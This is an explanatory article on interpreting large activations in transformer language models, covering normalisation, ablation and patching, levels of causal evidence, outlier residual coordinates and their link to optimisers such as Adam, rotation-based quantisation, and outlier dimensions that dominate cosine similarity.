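# What activation magnitude can and cannot tell interpretability researchers

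## Activations, normalisation and causal tests: the background

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it turns its input into its output. In a language model, these numbers are either weights, which are fixed by training and stay the same whatever text the model processes, or activations, which the model computes afresh for each piece of text. Even a mid-sized model computes millions of activations for a single sentence, so researchers have to choose which ones to examine first.

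Interpretability researchers often start by looking for large activations. The magnitude of a single activation is its absolute value, and the magnitude of a vector of activations is its length. A unit with an activation of 9 among neighbours near 0 stands out and may matter, but its size alone does not establish that. The value depends on the coordinates in which the software stores the vector, and the next part of the model may rescale it before using it. If a unit's activation is large on every input, the fact that it is large does not distinguish one input from another. Interpreting a large activation therefore requires knowing the architecture around it and what happens when researchers change the activation.

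### How a transformer processes a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. Each vector is a list of numbers, with a few hundred in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks that alternate between attention blocks and feed-forward blocks, usually called MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Llama 2 7B, a widely studied open model from Meta, has 64 blocks, counting both kinds.

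Each block adds its output to the token's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added. Researchers say that a block "reads from" the stream and "writes to" it, and both terms mean multiplication by a matrix of weights.

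In most models a normalisation step, which brings the vector to a standard size, comes before each block. If h is the residual vector for one token and F is the block, the update is

h′ = h + F(norm(h)).

This design is called pre-norm. Each block takes a rescaled copy of the vector as input, but the stream itself is not rescaled. The original transformer normalised after each addition. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) showed that normalising each block's input instead, with one extra normalisation after the last block, gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training. GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA all use pre-norm, according to *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026). Some models differ, which matters when comparing magnitudes between models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists Gemma 2 and GLM-4 as normalising both the input and the output of every block, and OLMo 2 as normalising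 only the output. In a plain pre-norm model, each block's output is added to the stream without rescaling, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that the stream can grow a great deal with depth. A value of 20 may therefore be extreme in an early layer but ordinary in a late one.

An attention block moves information between tokens using several heads that work in parallel. For the current token, each head computes a score for that token and every earlier one, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average vectors computed from those tokens. A further matrix maps each head's average back to the width of the residual stream, and the block adds the results to the stream.

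An MLP block works on one token at a time. Its hidden units, called neurons, each have an input vector and an output vector, both made of weights. To compute a neuron's activation, the model takes the dot product of the normalised residual vector and the neuron's input vector, then applies a simple non-linear function. The block's output is the sum of all the output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. An activation of 8 on an output vector of length 0.1 therefore changes the residual stream less than an activation of 1 on an output vector of length 2. In the Llama family, each neuron has two input vectors, and its activation is the product of two dot products, one of which first passes through the non-linear function. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes this design in detail.

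After the last block, the model normalises the residual vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Only differences between logits affect these probabilities, so experimenters often report a difference, such as the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that a logit also splits into a sum with one term for each head, each MLP block and the original token vector, because each block adds its output to the residual vector and the unembedding is linear. The split works if the scale of the final normalisation is held constant, and each term covers only a component's direct contribution. The component's effects through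 later blocks are counted in the terms for those blocks.

### What normalisation does to a large number

Two versions of the normalisation step are common. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper version, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction, and Llama and many other recent models use it. For a vector h of n numbers with mean μ, the i-th number becomes

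RMSNorm: gᵢ · hᵢ / RMS, where RMS = √((h₁² + … + hₙ²) / n)

LayerNorm: gᵢ · (hᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ, where σ = √(((h₁ − μ)² + … + (hₙ − μ)²) / n).

The gains gᵢ and offsets bᵢ are weights. When the mean is zero and there are no offsets, the two formulas agree.

With every gain set to 1 and every offset to 0, RMSNorm and LayerNorm give different results for the four-number residual vector h = (9, 1, 3, 3). The squares sum to 100 and average 25, so the RMS is 5 and RMSNorm gives (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6). LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, 4, to get (5, −3, −1, −1), then divides by the standard deviation, 3, to get about (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33). The second coordinate is the smallest in h but the second largest in absolute value after LayerNorm, so the ranking of coordinates by size in the residual stream may differ from their ranking in the normalised vector that the next block uses.

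If the first number in the stream rises from 9 to 99 and the others stay the same, RMSNorm gives roughly (2.00, 0.02, 0.06, 0.06). The main effect is to shrink the other three coordinates to about a tenth of their previous values. The first grows only from 1.8 to 2.0, which is close to the maximum possible with four numbers. The gains then rescale each coordinate, so a gain of 0.01 on the first would bring it into the block as 0.02. Multiplying all four original numbers by the same positive factor, however, leaves the output of either formula unchanged.

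### Length, direction and the choice of basis

The length, or L2 norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. For (9, 1, 3, 3), it is 10. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For the same vector and u = (1, 1, 1, 1), it is 9 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 16. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths, here 16 / (10 × 2) = 0.8. It ignores length and runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for the same direction. The dot product is the basic operation a transformer uses to read the residual stream. A neuron reads the stream by taking the dot product of its input vector with the normalised residual vector. A large result can mean that the two vectors point the same way or that one of them is long.

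A basis is a set of directions used to write a vector as a list of coordinates. The vector (10, 0, 0, 0) has one large coordinate and three zeros. Along the four perpendicular directions ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1), the same vector has coordinates (5, 5, 5, 5), each of which is its dot product with one of the directions. Its length is still 10, but it no longer has an outlier coordinate. The contrast is sharper with more coordinates. A vector of length 10 that lies along one of 4,096 axes would have coordinates of typical size 10/√4096, or about 0.16, in a randomly oriented basis.

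For some activations, one basis is more meaningful than the others, and Elhage and colleagues call it privileged. They count tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as having a privileged basis. In an MLP block, for example, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons before that step would change the model's output. Elhage and colleagues argued that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate it and adjust the surrounding matrices without changing what the model does. Looking at its individual coordinates would therefore make little sense. However, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) confirmed in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some residual coordinates in trained models take extreme values, far from the even spread that an arbitrary basis would produce.

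### Four conclusions from one large number

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.5 over many texts but reaches 6 on the prompt "The Colosseum is in". People use a finding like this to support four conclusions, each of which needs different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the presence of something in the input, such as a famous landmark, activates the neuron. A single reading of 6 cannot establish even this, since the neuron might reach 6 on any short sentence that begins with "The". The researcher has to compare texts that have the proposed property with similar texts that lack it.

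Activations alone don't show which of two neurons matters more, because a neuron's effect also depends on the length of its output vector, what normalisation does to that vector, and how strongly later parts of the model read in its direction. A neuron with an activation of 6 may therefore matter less than a neighbour with an activation of 2.

The stronger, causal claim is that the model answers "Rome" because the neuron fired. This could be false even if the neuron fires only on the Colosseum. Its output might point in a direction that no later component uses, or another component might cancel it.

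The strongest conclusion a researcher might draw from an activation is that the model is in a particular cognitive state, such as reasoning, recognising a test or being afraid. This requires evidence that the psychological term is accurate, as well as evidence of the unit's causal role. For example, a unit can respond to frightened characters in fiction, and even cause the model to write about fear, without the model having any state that deserves to be called fear.

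### Tests that change an activation

Researchers usually go beyond logging by altering an activation while the model runs and observing how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution, commonly by replacing its activation in one of three ways. Zero ablation would set the imaginary neuron from 6 to 0. Mean ablation would set it to 0.5, its average over a collection of texts. Resample ablation would insert its value from another input, such as the 5 it reaches on "The Louvre is in".

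The three methods test different things. If setting the neuron to 0 lowers the logit for "Rome" but replacing its 6 with a 5 does almost nothing, the neuron probably helps the model handle landmarks in general and does little to distinguish the Colosseum from the Louvre. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an activation of zero has no special meaning, and they consider the mean slightly more principled. If a component always produces something near 50, the weights after it were trained on values near 50, and a zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. The resulting damage may be poor evidence of what the component normally does. Mean ablation has the same problem to a lesser degree, since the average of many activations need not resemble any one of them.

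Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one activation with its saved counterpart, and records how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows where the landmark makes a difference. What patching finds depends on how the two prompts differ. Patching from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds the components that deal with the language of the prompt, while using two prompts that differ only in "the city of" versus "the country of" finds those that determine which attribute the model recalls. Patching does not detect components that treat both prompts alike, even if their activations are large.

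Patching can run in either direction between a clean prompt and a corrupted one. Here the Colosseum prompt is clean, since it produces the answer under study, and the Louvre prompt is corrupted. Noising, which is the same as resample ablation, copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the clean value is necessary to keep the answer "Rome". Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether that value is sufficient to restore "Rome". The two tests can disagree. If the answer requires components A and B together, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If A or B is enough by itself, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one has no effect. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no role, especially since other components sometimes compensate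 for a missing one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing how the prompt is corrupted, or how the effect is measured, can change the conclusion.

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activations during a run, so that h becomes h + αv, where the number α sets the strength. In the four-number example, adding v = (0, 1, 0, 0) at strength 4 turns (9, 1, 3, 3) into (9, 5, 3, 3). In practice, v might be the average difference between a model's activations on requests it refuses and on requests it answers. If refusals become more frequent as α grows, the experimenter can influence refusal by adding v. This doesn't establish that the model uses that direction without steering, especially when the effect requires a larger shift along v than ordinary text produces.

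### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), discusses which claims these procedures can justify. It uses a ranking from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causal inference. Observation, the lowest level, establishes that two things go together. Intervention, the next level, establishes that changing one thing changes another. Counterfactuals, the highest level, concern what would have happened in a single case, given what did happen, such as how a model would have responded to a particular prompt if one activation had been different. Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at the level above. The paper's running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

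| Level | Typical procedure | What a researcher may say | What remains unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Logging activations, or training a classifier (a probe) on them | Activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Ablation, patching, steering | Changing these activations changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect will hold on new attacks |
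| Counterfactual | Analysis of one run with an explicit causal model | On this prompt, this change would have made the model refuse | The same change would work on other prompts |

Recording a magnitude, however striking, is observation, and so is finding that a unit fires on one topic and hardly anywhere else. A highly accurate probe is also observational evidence. Ferrando and colleagues stress that it shows a correlation between activations and labels but gives no evidence that the model uses the information.

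The boundary between the upper two levels is more debatable. Joshi and colleagues ask what a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have produced if its layer-5 activation had come from the Colosseum prompt. They say a counterfactual answer takes three steps: infer the hidden factors that explain the actual run, change the activation, and compute the result with those factors held fixed. Ordinary patching does only the second. One can object that a transformer is deterministic until it samples a token, so rerunning it with the altered activation gives the exact logits and there is nothing to infer. That seems right for raw activations. The case for requiring all three steps is more convincing when the question is about a concept. "Would it have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" refers to a variable that researchers may not have located, and overwriting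 a whole layer changes much else too.

The word "necessary" is confusing for a similar reason. Heimersheim and Nanda call a component necessary if corrupting it breaks the behaviour over a set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues reserve the word for the counterfactual level, though they recommend running both noising and denoising as a practical step towards that level.

They also ran a pilot study of how researchers word their findings, covering 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used language that a reader could take as stronger than the method supports, typically by reporting a patching result with a verb such as "encodes" or a phrase such as "the circuit". The share falls to 47% if some of those phrases are treated as convention. Language models did most of the annotation, with only moderate agreement among them, and the study counted hedged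 claims as if they were unhedged. The study measures wording, and they warn against reading it as a verdict on the findings.

Of the four conclusions about the imaginary neuron, logging can establish only presence, and only with well-chosen comparison texts. Showing importance, in the sense of effect on the output, requires an intervention. So does supporting a causal claim, which belongs at the counterfactual level if it concerns one particular answer. A claim about a cognitive state is harder to place, because interventions alone cannot settle how a unit should be labelled. Joshi and colleagues describe a feature that matches the label "honesty" on a set of examples in which the honest texts are also the formal ones. Steering with that feature might reliably change the model's answers, but "formality" would fit the results equally well until somebody tested the feature on honest texts written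 casually.

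## Large coordinates in the residual stream: what rotating a model shows

In many trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream are much larger than the rest. Tim Dettmers, who works on running language models at low numerical precision, found values up to 20 times as large as those in any other coordinate. Interpretability researchers will want to know what such a coordinate represents. It is also puzzling that the large values line up with single coordinates, because a transformer's equations treat all directions in the stream almost identically.

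### The rotation argument

A rotation R is a square matrix whose rows are perpendicular vectors of length 1. It follows that RᵀR is the identity matrix, where Rᵀ is R with rows and columns swapped, and that R preserves lengths and dot products. (The definition also admits reflections, which make no difference here.)

Let A be any matrix that writes to the stream, including the table of token vectors, and B any matrix that reads from it, including the unembedding. Replace every A with RA and every B with BRᵀ. Each contribution to the stream is now R times what it was, so the stream holds Rh where it used to hold h. If normalisation only divides by the root mean square, it divides by the same number as before, because R preserves length. The next block then computes

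BRᵀ · norm(Rh) = BRᵀR · norm(h) = B · norm(h),

which is exactly its old input. It therefore produces its old output, and the same reasoning carries through every later block to the logits. The two models compute the same function, although nearly every number in the stream is different.

Suppose the stream has four coordinates and the rows of R are ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1). R turns the stream vector (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). If a neuron's input vector is (1, 2, 0, 0), its dot product with the original stream vector is 8. The rotated input vector is (1.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5), and its dot product with (4, 4, 4, 4) is 6 + 6 − 2 − 2, which is also 8.

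A random rotation spreads a lone coordinate of 60 across all 1,280 dimensions of the stream, so the new coordinates have a typical size of 60/√1280, or about 1.7. The spread is not perfectly even, but on average fewer than one of the new coordinates would exceed 6.

Real normalisation layers complicate this in two ways. First, they apply a separate gain to each coordinate. Before gains, RMSNorm turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 0, 0, 0) and the rotated vector (4, 4, 4, 4) into (1, 1, 1, 1). A gain of 0.01 on the first coordinate and 1 on the others changes these to (0.02, 0, 0, 0) and (0.01, 1, 1, 1), which are no longer rotated copies of each other. Second, LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (6, −2, −2, −2) but (4, 4, 4, 4) into zero. This subtraction removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1), so it singles out that direction but no individual coordinate.

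One can remove both complications from a trained pre-norm model without changing its outputs, by multiplying the gains into the matrices that read the normalised vector and subtracting the mean from everything the model writes to the stream, so LayerNorm has no mean left to remove. The rotation argument is then exact. During training, however, each gain is a separate weight tied to one coordinate, so training may treat that coordinate differently from an arbitrary direction.

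### Kurtosis as a test for a privileged basis

Elhage and colleagues ran experiments in 2023 to investigate this mismatch between the argument and Dettmers's outliers. They used a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual dimensions, and counted any value above 6 in absolute size as an outlier. Over a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a typical layer had 20 to 60 dimensions that produced an outlier at least once, and later layers had more such dimensions.

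A threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so the researchers also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. For numbers x with mean μ, it is the average of (x − μ)⁴ divided by the square of the average of (x − μ)². They computed it over the coordinates of each token's residual vector, then averaged over many tokens.

Without a privileged basis, the expected kurtosis is 3. The axes are then arbitrary, so each feature in the stream lies in a random direction relative to them. The standard way to choose a random direction is to draw each coordinate independently from a Gaussian distribution and rescale the vector. If a residual vector sums many such features, its coordinates are sums of Gaussians and so are also Gaussian. For a Gaussian variable z with mean 0 and variance 1, integration by parts gives E[z⁴] = 3E[z²] = 3, and rescaling z does not change its kurtosis. By contrast,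 a vector with one coordinate of 60 and 1,279 zeros has a kurtosis of 1,278.

Kurtosis well above 3 implies that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that they are arbitrary, since features with Gaussian activations would also give 3. In the 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations.

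### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the heavy-tailed activations, because it is the only step in the forward pass that depends on the basis. Elhage and colleagues trained a model whose LayerNorm skipped the mean subtraction and used a single learned scale for all coordinates. This model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

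The other possible cause was rounding error. Computers store activations with limited precision, and adding a small number to a very large one loses digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that training puts large features on their own coordinates to avoid this error. If so, rotating a trained model should damage it. Elhage and colleagues rotated the single-scale variant, for which the argument is exact. On average, the model's loss rose slightly from about 3.02, by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

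Rounding might still affect the gradients during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations inserted between the stream and the blocks. In the "shared rotation" model, every block applied the same rotation when reading from the stream and its transpose when writing to it, so all the blocks computed in one basis while the stream stored its vectors in another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own rotation, so no two blocks shared a basis.

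Both models matched the ordinary one in performance, and in both the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. Rotating the shared model's activations into the basis its blocks computed in brought back heavy tails about as strong as the ordinary model's. The independent model had only slightly heavy tails at the inputs of its MLP blocks, mostly in early layers. So the outliers appeared in the basis in which the blocks' weights were stored, and they were large only when many layers shared that basis.

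This pointed to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. Most language models use Adam or a close variant, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η · mᵢ / (√vᵢ + ε).

Here mᵢ is a running average of the gradient for weight i, vᵢ is a running average of its square, η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. On the first step, the ratio is close to 1 or −1 for every weight with a non-zero gradient. For a gradient of (3, 1), Adam therefore moves both weights equally, along (1, 1). If the axes turn by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41), and Adam moves along (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. Plain gradient descent would move along (3, 1) in the original axes in both cases. So Adam's path depends on the coordinates used to store the weights, even where the model's function does not.

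Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the large coordinates to the Adam optimiser. They reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations and did not train a model with any other optimiser. They also allowed that a mechanism they had not identified might contribute.

### Training with other optimisers

The direct test is to train the same model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the gradient by the same learning rate for every weight. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 under Adam but stayed near 0 under SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

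*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in larger models when it compared optimisers on a GPT-2 design with 130 million parameters. The paper also introduced OrthoAdam, which keeps Adam's speed but changes its basis. OrthoAdam multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's averages and step sizes in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the resulting update back. The table lists some of the paper's runs. Lower perplexity means a model predicts text better.

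| Optimiser | Learned scale in normalisation | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| Adam | One for all coordinates | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as long | One for all coordinates | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times as long | One for all coordinates | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One for all coordinates | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

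With a single scale, changing only the basis of Adam's averages removed the outliers with almost no increase in perplexity. This is strong evidence that Adam's use of the stored coordinates can cause them. It is not the only possible cause, because the outliers returned under OrthoAdam when the model had separate gains (last row). Elhage and colleagues had earlier removed LayerNorm's gains, still found outliers, and concluded that normalisation was not responsible. But if gains and Adam can each produce outliers, we would not expect removing the gains while keeping Adam to eliminate them.

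The attention softmax also affects kurtosis. All the runs in the table used a modified softmax that adds 1 to the denominator, so that a head's attention weights can sum to less than one. With the ordinary softmax, kurtosis under OrthoAdam rose from 3.0 to 323.0. In a longer run of the 130-million-parameter GPT-2, the high kurtosis was mostly at the first token, where it was 446, compared with 20 for the other tokens. Extreme values at the first token are largely a separate phenomenon called massive activations. In a Llama 2 design of the same size, kurtosis at later tokens was 170 with either Adam or OrthoAdam alone, and fell to 7 only when OrthoAdam was combined with the modified softmax.

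In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues kept Adam but removed the normalisation layers, with other changes to keep training stable. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis averaged over 600 in the standard pre-norm model but peaked below 10 in the modified one, at a similar loss. These figures are not comparable with Kaul and colleagues', because He, Noci and colleagues first compute each coordinate's typical size over many inputs and then take the kurtosis of those sizes without centring them, so their minimum is 1, when all coordinates are equally large. They also found that lower learning rates reduce outliers, and that SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in a rotated basis derived from the gradients, reduced kurtosis from 43.6 to 5.1 in a 125-million-parameter model. They attribute extreme outliers to the combination of normalisation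 layers and optimisers that scale each weight's step separately, which fits the evidence better than attributing them to Adam alone.

### Muon and the limits of the optimiser explanation

Muon, a newer optimiser, computes the update for a whole weight matrix at once. It factors the averaged gradient as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold perpendicular directions and Σ holds the strength of the gradient along each, and then uses UVᵀ, which sets every strength to 1. Rotating the gradient therefore rotates the update in the same way. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that gradient descent, Muon and another optimiser, Shampoo, have this property, whereas Adam and several related optimisers do not. The theorems concern rotations inside a product of two weight matrices, not rotations of the residual stream, but the property is the same.

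Muon did not get rid of outliers by itself in one set of experiments, although the preceding argument suggests that it might. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon in its usual form, which leaves the token embeddings to Adam. Using Muon for the embeddings as well reduced it to 361, while keeping Adam for the embeddings but switching to a single normalisation scale reduced it to 67. It fell to 0.04 only with Muon, the single scale and two more learned matrices, one next to the embeddings and one before the unembedding, which can spread large embedding values over many coordinates. The full recipe also prevented outliers in a run of one trillion tokens.

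Knowing that a model was trained with Muon is therefore not enough to tell whether its residual coordinates contain outliers. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that developers who train with Muon typically use Adam for embeddings and biases. It also reports that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, with a variant of Muon.

Results for Shampoo are harder to reconcile with the theory. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with up to six optimisers and measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median near the end of the network. Muon had the lowest ratio, as one would expect, but Shampoo had the highest, even though it respects rotations. By contrast, He and colleagues had found few outliers with a close equivalent of Shampoo. The two groups used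 different architectures, measured different layers and summarised outliers differently, and nobody seems to have established which difference matters. Respecting rotations removes one reason for large values to line up with the axes, but it does not guarantee that the largest value will be small.

### Rotating full-size models to compress them

Engineers now routinely rotate full-size language models for quantisation, which stores numbers in a few bits to save memory and time. A simple 4-bit scheme divides the range between the largest value and its negative into equal steps, with seven on each side of zero. If one of 1,280 coordinates is 60 and the others are around 1, each step is 60/7, or about 8.6. Everything smaller than 4.3 rounds to zero, which erases nearly everything except the outlier. After a random rotation, the typical coordinate is about 2 and the largest perhaps 7, so the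 steps are about 1 wide and rounding preserves much more of the vector.

*QuaRot* (2024) describes a method that uses this by multiplying the weight matrices by a randomised Hadamard matrix, a rotation whose entries all have the same absolute value. This spreads a lone large coordinate out evenly. The four-dimensional rotation above is a small Hadamard matrix. At sufficient precision, the rotation does not change the model's output, but it can greatly reduce the error from later rounding. When Park and colleagues rounded the weights and activations of their Adam-trained model to 4 bits, perplexity was 14,476 without QuaRot and 16.6 with it.

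Later methods mostly look for a better rotation. According to the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), SpinQuant learns its main rotations by optimisation, while DFRot refines QuaRot's rotation by giving extra weight to tokens with massive activations. ReSpinQuant learns a separate rotation for each layer. *ReSpinQuant* (2026) reports perplexities of 7.82 for QuaRot, 7.50 for SpinQuant and 7.24 for its own method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 4 bits. *SignRot* (2026) adds a sign adjustment to existing rotations, which raised QuaRot's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 65.0% to 67.2% for one model. None of these rotations changes what the model computes before rounding, so the differences in their results reflect how well each basis suits rounding.

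Even for quantisation, the size of the outliers can be a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model loses. Vlassis and colleagues compared 760-million-parameter models trained to the same loss with different optimisers, rounding each to 4 bits without rotation. The Shampoo model, which had the largest outliers, kept an average accuracy of 59.3%, while the Muon model, which had the smallest, fell to 50.0%. They attribute this to how rounding errors accumulate across layers, which the largest value in any one layer does not capture.

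### What a large residual coordinate can record

A residual coordinate may be large because of the optimiser, the learning rate or the gains in the normalisation layers, rather than because it represents a concept. Models can also perform about as well without such coordinates. Kaul and colleagues' largest pair of models, with 1.4 billion parameters, had perplexities of 13.4 with outliers and 13.3 without.

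A large coordinate can still affect the model's output. Rotation changes the list of numbers but keeps every direction. In the rotated model, the old axis is a direction spread over all 1,280 coordinates, and the dot product of the stream with that direction is still 60. Removing the component along it has the same effect on the output as setting the large coordinate to zero in the original model. Rotation does remove the original reason for singling out that direction.

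Kaul and colleagues go further and hypothesise that outlier coordinates correspond to no meaningful feature of the input, since the same ones are large whatever the text. Their evidence makes it unlikely that a constantly large coordinate marks a particular topic. However, a constant value can still serve a function, such as setting the scale of everything else after normalisation, and a model trained without outliers may perform that function another way. Ablating the outlier dimensions would test whether they matter to a finished model.

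### Why MLP neurons are different

The rotation argument requires that the model read and write the residual stream only through matrices that can absorb the rotation. Some activations inside attention heads can be rotated in the same way. In a standard head, attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so rotating queries and keys together leaves every score unchanged. Singh trained copies of a transformer that differed only by such rotations. The copies did not diverge under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%. The individual coordinates of a query vector are therefore as arbitrary to the model's function as those of the residual stream, and they depend as much on the basis in which the optimiser works.

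The hidden units of an MLP block cannot be rotated freely in this way, because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 3 and −1, and the function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is (3, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, −2.83), which ReLU changes to (1.41, 0), and rotating that back gives (1, 1). The rotation has changed what the block computes, and no fixed matrix placed after ReLU can undo this for every input. Swapping the two neurons would be harmless, however.

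Rotating the residual stream does not change the values of the hidden units, because the rotation cancels out before it reaches them, as *DFRot* (2024) explains for the Llama design. To spread out large values in the hidden units, QuaRot therefore has to insert an extra Hadamard step after the non-linear function, which the model computes each time it runs, and adjust the next matrix to compensate. A neuron with an activation of 9 in the original model still has an activation of 9 after the residual stream is rotated. This makes an individual neuron a better-defined object of study than an individual residual coordinate, though the neuron may not stand for a single concept.

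## Outlier dimensions: dominant in similarity scores, uneven in function

Researchers often use cosine similarity to judge whether a model represents two words or sentences alike. In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh reported that almost any two words score as nearly identical in the last layer of GPT-2. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced this to a handful of outlier dimensions, which they call rogue dimensions, and then tested whether the same dimensions matter to the model's predictions.

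### How one coordinate can decide a cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(u, v) = u₁v₁ / (|u||v|) + u₂v₂ / (|u||v|) + … + uₙvₙ / (|u||v|).

The vectors u = (20, 1, 2, −2) and v = (20, 2, −2, −1) both have length √409. Their cosine similarity is 400/409, or about 0.98, and all of it comes from the first coordinate. The other three coordinates contribute 2/409, −4/409 and 2/409, which sum to zero, so the vectors are perpendicular on those coordinates despite their high overall similarity.

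A first coordinate of 20 for every token squeezes the cosine similarities together but keeps their order. A vector that matches u = (20, 1, 2, −2) on the other three coordinates scores 1.00 with it, and one that is opposite on all three, (20, −1, −2, 2), still scores 0.96. A large coordinate that varies between tokens can also change the order. The vector (5, 1, 2, −2) matches u on the last three coordinates but scores only 0.92, lower than (20, −1, −2, 2).

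Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each coordinate contributes to cosine similarity in the 12-layer, 768-coordinate versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four language models from 2018 and 2019. They ran Wikipedia text through each model and averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In layer 10 of XLNet, the average cosine similarity was 0.887, and a single coordinate supplied 99.0% of it. In layer 11, the average was 0.981, and a single coordinate supplied 99.6%. Coordinate 667 averaged 180 in XLNet's final layer, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In GPT-2's final layer, three coordinates supplied 97% of the average similarity. In word2vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector, no coordinate supplied more than 11%.

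Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the large coordinates only raised all the similarity scores or also changed which pairs looked similar. They deleted the top coordinate and recomputed every similarity. The new scores explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones in XLNet's final layer, and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 82% after one coordinate was deleted but only 23% after three were. So in these layers, cosine similarity mostly depends on one to three coordinates. These coordinates often took distinctive values for full stops and for the first token of the input. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) likewise traced the outliers in BERT and RoBERTa to the vectors that encode a token's position, and to layer normalisation.

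### Standardising the coordinates

A simple remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean over a body of text and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the first coordinate in the example has mean 18 and standard deviation 4, and the others have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Then u becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −1), v becomes (0.5, 1, −1, −0.5), and their cosine similarity drops from 0.98 to 0.10.

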